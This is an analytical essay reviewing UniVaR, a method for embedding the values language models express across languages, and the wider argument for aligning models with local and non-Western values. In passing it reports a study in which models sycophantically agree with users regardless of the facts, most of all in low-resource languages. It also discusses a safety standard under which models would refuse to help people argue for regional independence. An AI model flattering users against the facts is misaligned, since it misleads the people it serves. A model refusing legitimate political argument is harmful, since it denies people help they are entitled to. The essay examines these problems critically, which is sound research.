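To test UniVaR, the group gave it single answers to new questions and checked whether it could identify which model had written each answer and in which language. The questions came from three questionnaires used in social science and from ValuePrism, a large collection of everyday situations that involve values. In the main test, a classifier found the 50 most similar answers and chose the most common pairing of model and language among them. In a second test, the group trained a linear classifier on UniVaR's embeddings.

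| Embedding | Similar answers | Linear classifier | Linear classifier, right label among its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.78% | 0.78% | 7.8% |
| Nomic Embed, UniVaR's starting point | 1.03% | 7.11% | 33.29% |
| LaBSE, the best ordinary embedding | 4.03% | 11.76% | 47.48% |
| UniVaR | 20.37% | 18.67% | 61.70% |

One passage in the thesis gives the number of labels as 143, but the reported chance rate fits 127. UniVaR's accuracy was five times LaBSE's in the main test but only about 1.6 times LaBSE's with the linear classifier. Ordinary embeddings therefore already contain many of the clues that identify a model, and UniVaR's training makes them much more prominent.

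UniVaR's 20.37% probably reflects a mixture of recognising models and recognising languages, but it does not show which contributes more. The score gives each of the 127 model-language combinations equal weight, so a classifier that always identified the language but guessed the model at random would average 19.7% (25/127), and one that always identified the model but guessed the language would average 11.8% (15/127).

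Cahyawijaya and colleagues added a control to check that UniVaR's accuracy depended on values. They asked the models questions that do not involve values, such as how to program a text-search algorithm in Python. UniVaR's accuracy fell to 2.55%, while the ordinary embeddings scored between 2.64% and 6.58%. This rules out the explanation that UniVaR detects a trait equally visible in everything a model writes. It could still be detecting habits that appear only in advice, such as telling people to consult a professional or listing considerations on both sides. A stricter control would use questions that ask for advice but involve no conflict of values, such as how to store potatoes.

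Another check used European Parliament speeches translated into English. UniVaR identified the original language correctly 8.43% of the time, compared with 12% to 18% for ordinary embeddings. When the group recast the sentences as questions and answers and added a machine translation, UniVaR's accuracy rose to 17.12%. This was still below all the ordinary sentence embeddings, but the rise shows that UniVaR captures some traces of translation when a text resembles its training data.

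### The map of languages

The group also projected the embeddings onto a flat map. Answers in the same language mostly lie together, even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close to each other, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute to Confucian and Buddhist values. They attribute the grouping of German, French and Spanish to European values, and that of Indonesian, Malay and Arabic to Islamic values. English is some distance from the other European languages, similar to the position of English-speaking countries on a map based on the World Values Survey.

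Part of this pattern could have causes other than values. Malay and Indonesian are closely related languages, so translation software may leave similar traces in both. English answers are the only ones that never went through translation, which could also set them apart. Indonesian and Arabic are unrelated, so their closeness is harder to explain this way and is the map's best evidence for an effect of values. But UMAP, the method used to draw the map, preserves near neighbours better than large distances, and the comparison with the survey map is only by eye. The UniVaR map also contains no answers from people, so it can show that models answer similarly in Indonesian and Arabic, but not that they answer as Indonesians or Arabs would.

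ChatGPT's answers to a question about whether to get vaccinated with an "experimental product" or wait illustrate what the distances mean. In English, it replied that it could not give personal medical advice and recommended asking a health professional. In Chinese, it said that vaccination is very important because it prevents disease, and advised eligible people to get vaccinated as soon as possible. The paper describes this difference as one between freedom of choice and social responsibility.

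The advice clearly differs, but neither label fits well. The English answer does not mention freedom and reads like a standard refusal to give medical advice. The Chinese answer mentions preventing disease but no duty to other people. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT more thoroughly in English to avoid giving medical advice. The difference would still matter to users, but it would reflect safety training more than culture.

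Some of the other examples are more convincing. When a user asked about ignoring a friend for a month over an unintended insult, ChatGPT suggested some temporary distance when answering in Chinese and an open conversation when answering in Indonesian. Those are different ideas of how to treat a friend, though a single answer in each language may not be typical. The examples of shared values are less informative. ChatGPT in French and a version of Mixtral in German both advised against writing software to trace a killer's IP address, but most models would probably give that advice in any language.

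### Models trained on translated text

A model that learns Arabic largely from translated English may also learn English speakers' opinions. The UniVaR results are consistent with this. For JAIS, an Arabic and English model trained on a large amount of translated text, the two languages' average positions are close together. For Yi, a Chinese model trained on more natural text, Chinese and English are further apart. Cahyawijaya concludes that training on translations may improve a model's command of a language while misrepresenting the culture of its speakers.

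This is plausible, but the comparison involves few models, and they differ in languages, size and developer as well as data. The thesis also lists SeaLLM, a Southeast Asian model, as "translation-heavy" in a table but then uses it as an example of training on natural text. Style could also contribute, since a model that learned Arabic from translations may write Arabic that sounds like English, and its answers would then look more English once translated back. Training the same model once on original Arabic and once on translated Arabic would separate these explanations much better.

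The finding matters for Cahyawijaya's other work because InstructAlign depends on translations, which are often the easiest data to get for a local language. If translated text does carry over values from the source language, InstructAlign could improve a model's Javanese while making its opinions less typical of Javanese speakers.

### Moving Phi-2 towards Chinese answers

In another experiment, the group changed a model's answers and used UniVaR to track the change. They applied DPO to Phi-2, a small model trained on English, using questions from ValuePrism. The preferred answers were Chinese responses from two other models, ChatGLM and SeaLLM, and the rejected answers were English responses. One sentence in the thesis describes the change as going from Chinese to English, but the figure and the choice of preferred answers show that it went from English to Chinese.

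After 3,000 training steps, Phi-2's average distance from the Chinese answers had fallen from 9.72 to 5.00, and its distance from the English ones had risen from 3.50 to 8.29. At 1,000 steps the distances were still 9.46 and 3.79, so most of the change came later.

The content of the answers changed as well. The original Phi-2 answered "Not very important" when asked how important it was that friends and family could rely on it completely. The final version said that life, family and friends were inseparable. But its English had also become odder. Its advice on whether to laugh at a friend's unfunny joke was "do not laugh out loud, but laugh in the best way". Phi-2 had apparently picked up some of the phrasing of its new examples along with their opinions, and the distances combine both effects. ChatGLM and SeaLLM were also among the eight models UniVaR was trained on. The experiment shows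 that UniVaR can track how closely one model imitates others, which could be useful to developers, but it doesn't show how much of the movement was a change in values.

### Language as a proxy for culture

Even a perfect measure of the values a model expresses in a language would not distinguish between the cultures that share it. UniVaR gives each model one set of values for Spanish, which is spoken in Madrid, Lima and Mexico City, and one for English, which is widely used in India and Nigeria. Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that using a culture's main language does not guarantee an accurate picture of the culture. Cahyawijaya's thesis lists this reliance on language as a limitation to address in later work.

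In Indonesia, Javanese Muslims, Balinese Hindus and Batak Christians all use Indonesian, so the map's single region for Indonesian is a poor guide to the values of any one group. None of the country's local languages is among the 25, which leaves the method untested on the languages at the centre of Cahyawijaya's research. In his thesis, he justifies treating the included languages as underrepresented by arguing that every language except English is culturally underrepresented. He uses the term much more narrowly elsewhere in the thesis.

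There was a practical reason to leave these languages out, since most models of the time wrote them too badly for anyone to infer values from the results. The best current models could probably answer in Javanese and Sundanese, but translating the answers into English would remove some of the evidence, such as the choice between polite *mboten* and everyday *ora*. UniVaR treats style as noise. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for making models more sensitive to culture, counts tone, formality and indirectness as cultural signals, which seems the better choice for Javanese.

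### Comparing models with people

In later work, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Portrait* that tests of models' values should be grounded in human data. On a much larger scale, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and placed models and people in a shared space with one dimension for each of ten Schwartz values, such as security, tradition and achievement.

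The populations of the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. This gap varied a good deal between models. On a related measure, distance from the worldwide human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.505 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.608, compared with a human baseline of 0.527.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the UniVaR map. A model's Chinese and English answers could differ in the same direction as the views of Chinese and American respondents but still be unlike what most people in either country would say. The survey method also has weaknesses. It relies on the small set of dimensions that Cahyawijaya and colleagues wanted to avoid, and its results depend on context. When Zhang and colleagues described a situation with pressure from social norms, eight of the ten values shifted significantly.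 To combine the two approaches, researchers could ask people in several countries UniVaR's open questions, translate their answers in the same way, and check whether those answers fall near the models' answers in the same language on the map.

Researchers have also looked for evidence of values inside the models. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, investigated how models represent seven types of value in 16 languages. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, changed such representations. They averaged a model's internal vectors over answers that express a value, such as tradition, and subtracted the average over answers that do not. Adding this difference while the model was running made it express the value more strongly.

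Vectors taken from English text also worked on questionnaires in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so models seem to represent these values in partly the same way across languages. This is compatible with UniVaR's findings, because a model could have a shared representation of tradition and still give it more weight in one language than in another. Changing a named value and checking the effect on the answers provides stronger evidence than successful classification, but it requires access to a model's internals. UniVaR needs only the answers, so it also works on commercial models.

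## The argument that alignment must reflect non-Western and local values

Cahyawijaya's research on languages and his research on values point to a common argument about how developers should align models. Its parts come from several texts, most of them with co-authors. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Alignment training gives a model particular values, and these lean towards the English-speaking West.
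2. A model that misrepresents a culture harms its members, and safety training protects people less when they use languages other than English.
3. Better command of a language does not by itself correct these problems.
4. Developers should therefore check and align a model's values language by language, with speakers taking part.

Cahyawijaya states some of this himself. In his thesis, he lists "Anglocentricity" and "monoculturalism" among the faults of English-only research, and he calls for a way to check whether a model represents diverse values in each language it supports. The claims about harm and safety, and the call for speakers to take part, come from a paper with sixteen authors. The third step is reconstructed from the UniVaR finding that translated training data may improve a model's command of a language while misrepresenting its speakers. The "therefore" is also reconstructed,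 because whose values models ought to have does not follow from facts about models alone.

### Where a model's values come from

People who rank a model's answers pass on some of their own outlook, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Managers and clients often decide which values the rankings should favour. The tests that developers use are also biased, though this bias concerns knowledge more than values. Researchers at Cohere found that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, require knowledge of a particular culture, and that about 85% of its geography questions deal only with North America or Europe.

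In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries would, then compared the spread of the models' answers with that of real people's answers. The models imitated people from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

It is less clear that alignment training causes this. Preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality between countries, which would make sense if much of the imbalance came from pretraining text. "Western" is also a loose description, since most models in Zhang and colleagues' survey comparison were far from the population of any country. The argument's first step is therefore safer as a claim about training as a whole and about which people models understand best.

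### Harm and unequal protection

The fullest case for the second step is *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, a review by Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) for policymakers and researchers. It traces the language gap to shortages of good text, computing power and local researchers. Aya, a volunteer project run by Cohere's research arm, had 35 contributors for Burmese until civil war made them withdraw. The gap can also widen by itself, because developers increasingly train models on text from other models and use models to grade answers, and both methods work best in languages that models already handle well.

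Users may then get answers that ignore their customs or repeat stereotypes, and safety training may fail in their language. Peppin and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in languages with less data. Malicious users can exploit such gaps, but people who are just writing in their own language run into them too. Cohere's safety training across languages cut harmful answers from an Aya model by 78% to 89% in a test with adversarial prompts, which suggests that developers can do a lot about this problem.

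The paper recommends that governments support open safety tests, some translated and some written locally. It also recommends that they fund multilingual research and the computing power it needs, and encourage developers to report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. All sixteen authors, including Cahyawijaya, worked at Cohere or its research arm. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it would benefit from publicly funded data and from rivals disclosing which languages their models handle poorly.

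Much of the evidence comes from outside Cohere, however, and other reviews agree that safety research neglects most languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 300 publications for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found a growing gap between English and other languages, although three of the five authors also worked on the Cohere paper. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), who are not affiliated with Cohere, found that 189 of 207 studies dealt only or mainly with English.

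GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer tests matter more. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how readily six open models agree with users regardless of the facts. For each prompt in 38 languages, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prewritten replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining. Every model favoured agreement more often in languages nearly absent from instruction-tuning data, such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in well-supported ones. The difference ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

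In a language that a model handles poorly, its preference may partly reflect which reply has more predictable wording. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and leading commercial models may do better.

In the same study, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, showed almost no gap for the group of languages with limited data that their developers had targeted. One could object that if more training in a language removes the gap, developers could close it by translating their existing safety data, without considering local values.

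But translated safety data leaves out harms that the writers of the English original did not think of. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested the filter Llama Guard 3 on English examples about Southeast Asian cultures. The filter's score on one set of examples about Myanmar was less than half its score on the others. Since the examples were in English, the filter must have lacked knowledge of Myanmar rather than of the Burmese language. *SEA-Guard* (2026) similarly attributes poor results on Southeast Asian cultural tests to safety data that developers translate from English or generate from cultural keywords.

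Models with acceptable toxicity scores can also give answers that local annotators judge insensitive or harmful, as Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*. Training on the preferences of annotators from the cultures concerned reduced such answers without making the models less useful. The paper mainly summarises the group's own earlier experiments, so independent confirmation would help.

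Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) found in *IndoSafety* that even models made for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and local languages. They also criticised Cahyawijaya's Cendol models for using only 187 safety examples and relying on translated English tests.

### Whether better language skills are enough

A model that is fluent in Indonesian may not reflect Indonesian values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that the link between language skill and cultural alignment varies by model. In Google's Gemma family, better language skills went with closer alignment in every language tested, but other families showed no such regular pattern. The consistency of a model's answers predicted cultural alignment better than its language skills did, so random variation may account for some of the apparent cultural mismatch.

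*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for Indonesia. Pancasila, the official philosophy of the Indonesian state, has five principles: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. The group used GPT-4o to turn news stories into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible actions, and five Indonesians answered each one. A model's score is the average share of participants who chose the same action as the model. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models, at 51.5%, while always choosing the most popular action would score 61.6%.

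Supryadi and colleagues call this a substantial misalignment, but their data support a more favourable reading. Any two participants probably chose the same action only about 40% of the time, so GPT-5.4 agreed with the average participant more often than another participant did. The 61.6% target is also inflated, because with only five answers per question, chance often helps decide which action is chosen most.

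General progress also raised scores more than regional training did. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the score rose from 36.5% at 0.8 billion parameters to 50.8% at 27 billion. Sahabat-AI, which had regional training, scored less than one point higher than the Gemma model it was built from.

The models' responses were less like those of Indonesians when the models wrote their own answers. Most models proposed a solution meant to satisfy everyone, often more than 75% of the time, whereas people were more willing to insist, give way, compromise or avoid the conflict. Part of this difference arose because the people chose from a list and the models did not. Still, some regional models came closer to the human pattern than the leading general models did.

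Some ways of improving a model's language skills could make cultural differences harder to preserve. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) says that the space languages share inside a model is often biased towards English, and it weighs the benefits of knowledge transfer against the risk of cultural erasure. InstructAlign depends on this kind of transfer. The third step of the argument is valid as a warning that fluency does not guarantee cultural alignment, but the Indonesian results suggest that better general models can close much of the gap.

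### Disagreement within a culture

Aligning a model with "the values of Indonesians" assumes that Indonesians share the same values. In *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, a model could get the best possible score by always siding with the majority, yet it would contradict nearly four in ten participants and replace a Western stereotype with a national one.

A country's official values are also an unreliable substitute for its people's views. When Supryadi and colleagues told models to answer as Indonesian citizens guided by Pancasila, the state philosophy, most models' answers moved slightly away from those of Indonesians. GPT-5.4's alignment with them fell from 51.5% to 50.3%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 42.5% to 50.4%. The group suspects that the models understand Pancasila poorly. Another possible reason is that Indonesians don't consult it when they face a dilemma.

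A defender of local alignment can answer that a model should learn the whole range of views, not just the average. Jian and colleagues measure this by comparing how answers are distributed within a population. But learning that opinion is split 60 to 40 doesn't settle what the model should tell the person asking.

Including speakers of a language does not guarantee a fair range of views either. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that a few annotators often produced most of the Aya data for a language. The French data could therefore reflect life in France and neglect Quebec or Senegal.

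### Local majorities and individual rights

Local values can also conflict with a person's rights. IndoSafety classifies advocacy of regional separatism as a harm that models should refuse to assist, and it lists religious conversion among religion-related risks. A model that followed this standard would refuse to help a Papuan argue for independence, which would match the government's position better than the views of many Papuans.

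Under the list, models must also never present supernatural claims as scientific fact, however many people believe them. Azmi and colleagues thus had to choose which local norms a model should respect rather than simply follow majority opinion. They applied their choices partly with GPT-4o, an American model, which wrote the safe answers in the training data and judged whether the tested models' answers were harmful.

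Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to say what counts as harm, but a government may claim to speak for a community while silencing part of it. They warn that at least 22 countries require automated content moderation, which governments could use for censorship.

Developers can limit this danger by separating universal harms from local ones. For an Aya safety dataset, annotators in eight languages marked whether each harm would be recognised worldwide or depended on local culture or history. Developers could apply the universal list everywhere and add local protections, such as a rule against an ethnic slur unknown abroad. This works when a local rule gives people more protection, but when it takes away a freedom, developers need their own position on individual rights, which they can't get by measuring local opinion more accurately.

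### What speakers want from language technology

Speakers may also have more pressing needs than a model that shares their values. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto et al., 2025) analysed 811 responses from speakers of 70 local languages. Their ratings of six technologies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, put search first at 0.86 and machine translation second at 0.77. Digital assistants, for which a model's values matter most, came last at 0.66.

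This objection is weaker than the ranking suggests. On this scale, a technology that everyone called "important" would score 0.67, and even digital assistants scored very close to that. The questionnaire also did not include a rating of how much a model's values matter to respondents. More than 80% of respondents had a university education, and the group found them through its professional networks, which included teachers, journalists and language activists. People with little schooling or no internet access might have other priorities.

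Respondents from eastern Indonesia and those who speak endangered languages were keener than average on all six technologies. Priorities also varied between speakers of different Javanese dialects, which counts against treating each language as a single unit for alignment. The 17 respondents who speak nearly extinct languages were less interested in everything except search. An official told the researchers about the Beilel community, which has only five pairs of siblings who barely understand the language. They declined government help to revive it because they mostly speak other languages and saw no practical use for it.

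The linguist Steven Bird raises a more basic objection in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). Al Kautsar and colleagues cite him among researchers who want to prioritise work with communities over artefacts removed from their context. Both a dataset of Javanese sentences and UniVaR's map are artefacts of this kind.

Cahyawijaya's projects partly meet this objection, since volunteers can become co-authors and owners keep control of the datasets they register. But researchers still chose the tasks, and a native speaker who writes paragraphs on set topics has little say in what the technology is for. Consent is also a concern, since 11% of respondents in the Indonesian survey opposed using public text or recordings even to build technology for local languages. For participation to mean more than supplying data, speakers need to be able to change a project's aims or turn it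 down, as the Beilel community did.

### Several perspectives instead of one culture's

*Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on which Cahyawijaya was the sixth of thirteen authors, proposes a different approach to moral disagreement, in which a model sets out several moral perspectives and leaves the decision to the user. Their example is whether to kill one person to save five. Delphi, a model trained to reproduce people's moral judgements, answered only "No". Bang and colleagues would have the model explain that a rule against killing forbids it, while a principle of doing the most good for the most people requires it. They argue that moral norms change over time and differ between cultures, so giving a single verdict would lend a machine too much authority.

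The AiSocrates system first collects principles relevant to a question from about 300,000 everyday moral rules, from other models, and from a handwritten list based on Western and Eastern ethics. It ranks these and keeps up to three. A language model then writes a passage for each principle, taking its earlier passages into account. In one example, a user asked what to do about a housemate who planned to quarantine in their shared flat after a trip to Spain. One passage started from the duty to tell the housemate about the risk to others, and the next from a rule against spending time with sick friends.

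The group tested AiSocrates on 130 questions from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Annotators compared its answers with the columnists' without knowing which was which. They found several perspectives in 62% of AiSocrates' answers and about 67% of the columnists', a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 43% of AiSocrates' answers counted as coherent, because the answers tended to wander off the subject. That was a limitation of a 2021 language model and should be much less of a problem in current ones.

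This approach avoids picking one set of values for all speakers of Indonesian. It also suits the Papuan's question about independence, where a model could present the arguments on both sides. However, Bang and colleagues note that harmful principles would produce harmful advice, and they want a person to choose the principles for real use. Some users may also want guidance from within their own religion, and for them a neutral survey of options would reflect someone else's idea of good advice.

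The choice of principles can also introduce cultural bias. Most of AiSocrates's rules came from English-language datasets and its test questions came from readers of an American newspaper, so three perspectives from such sources could all be Western. To offer a Javanese user a useful range of perspectives, developers would have to ask Javanese people which principles they recognise, including ones they disagree about, and build those into the system.
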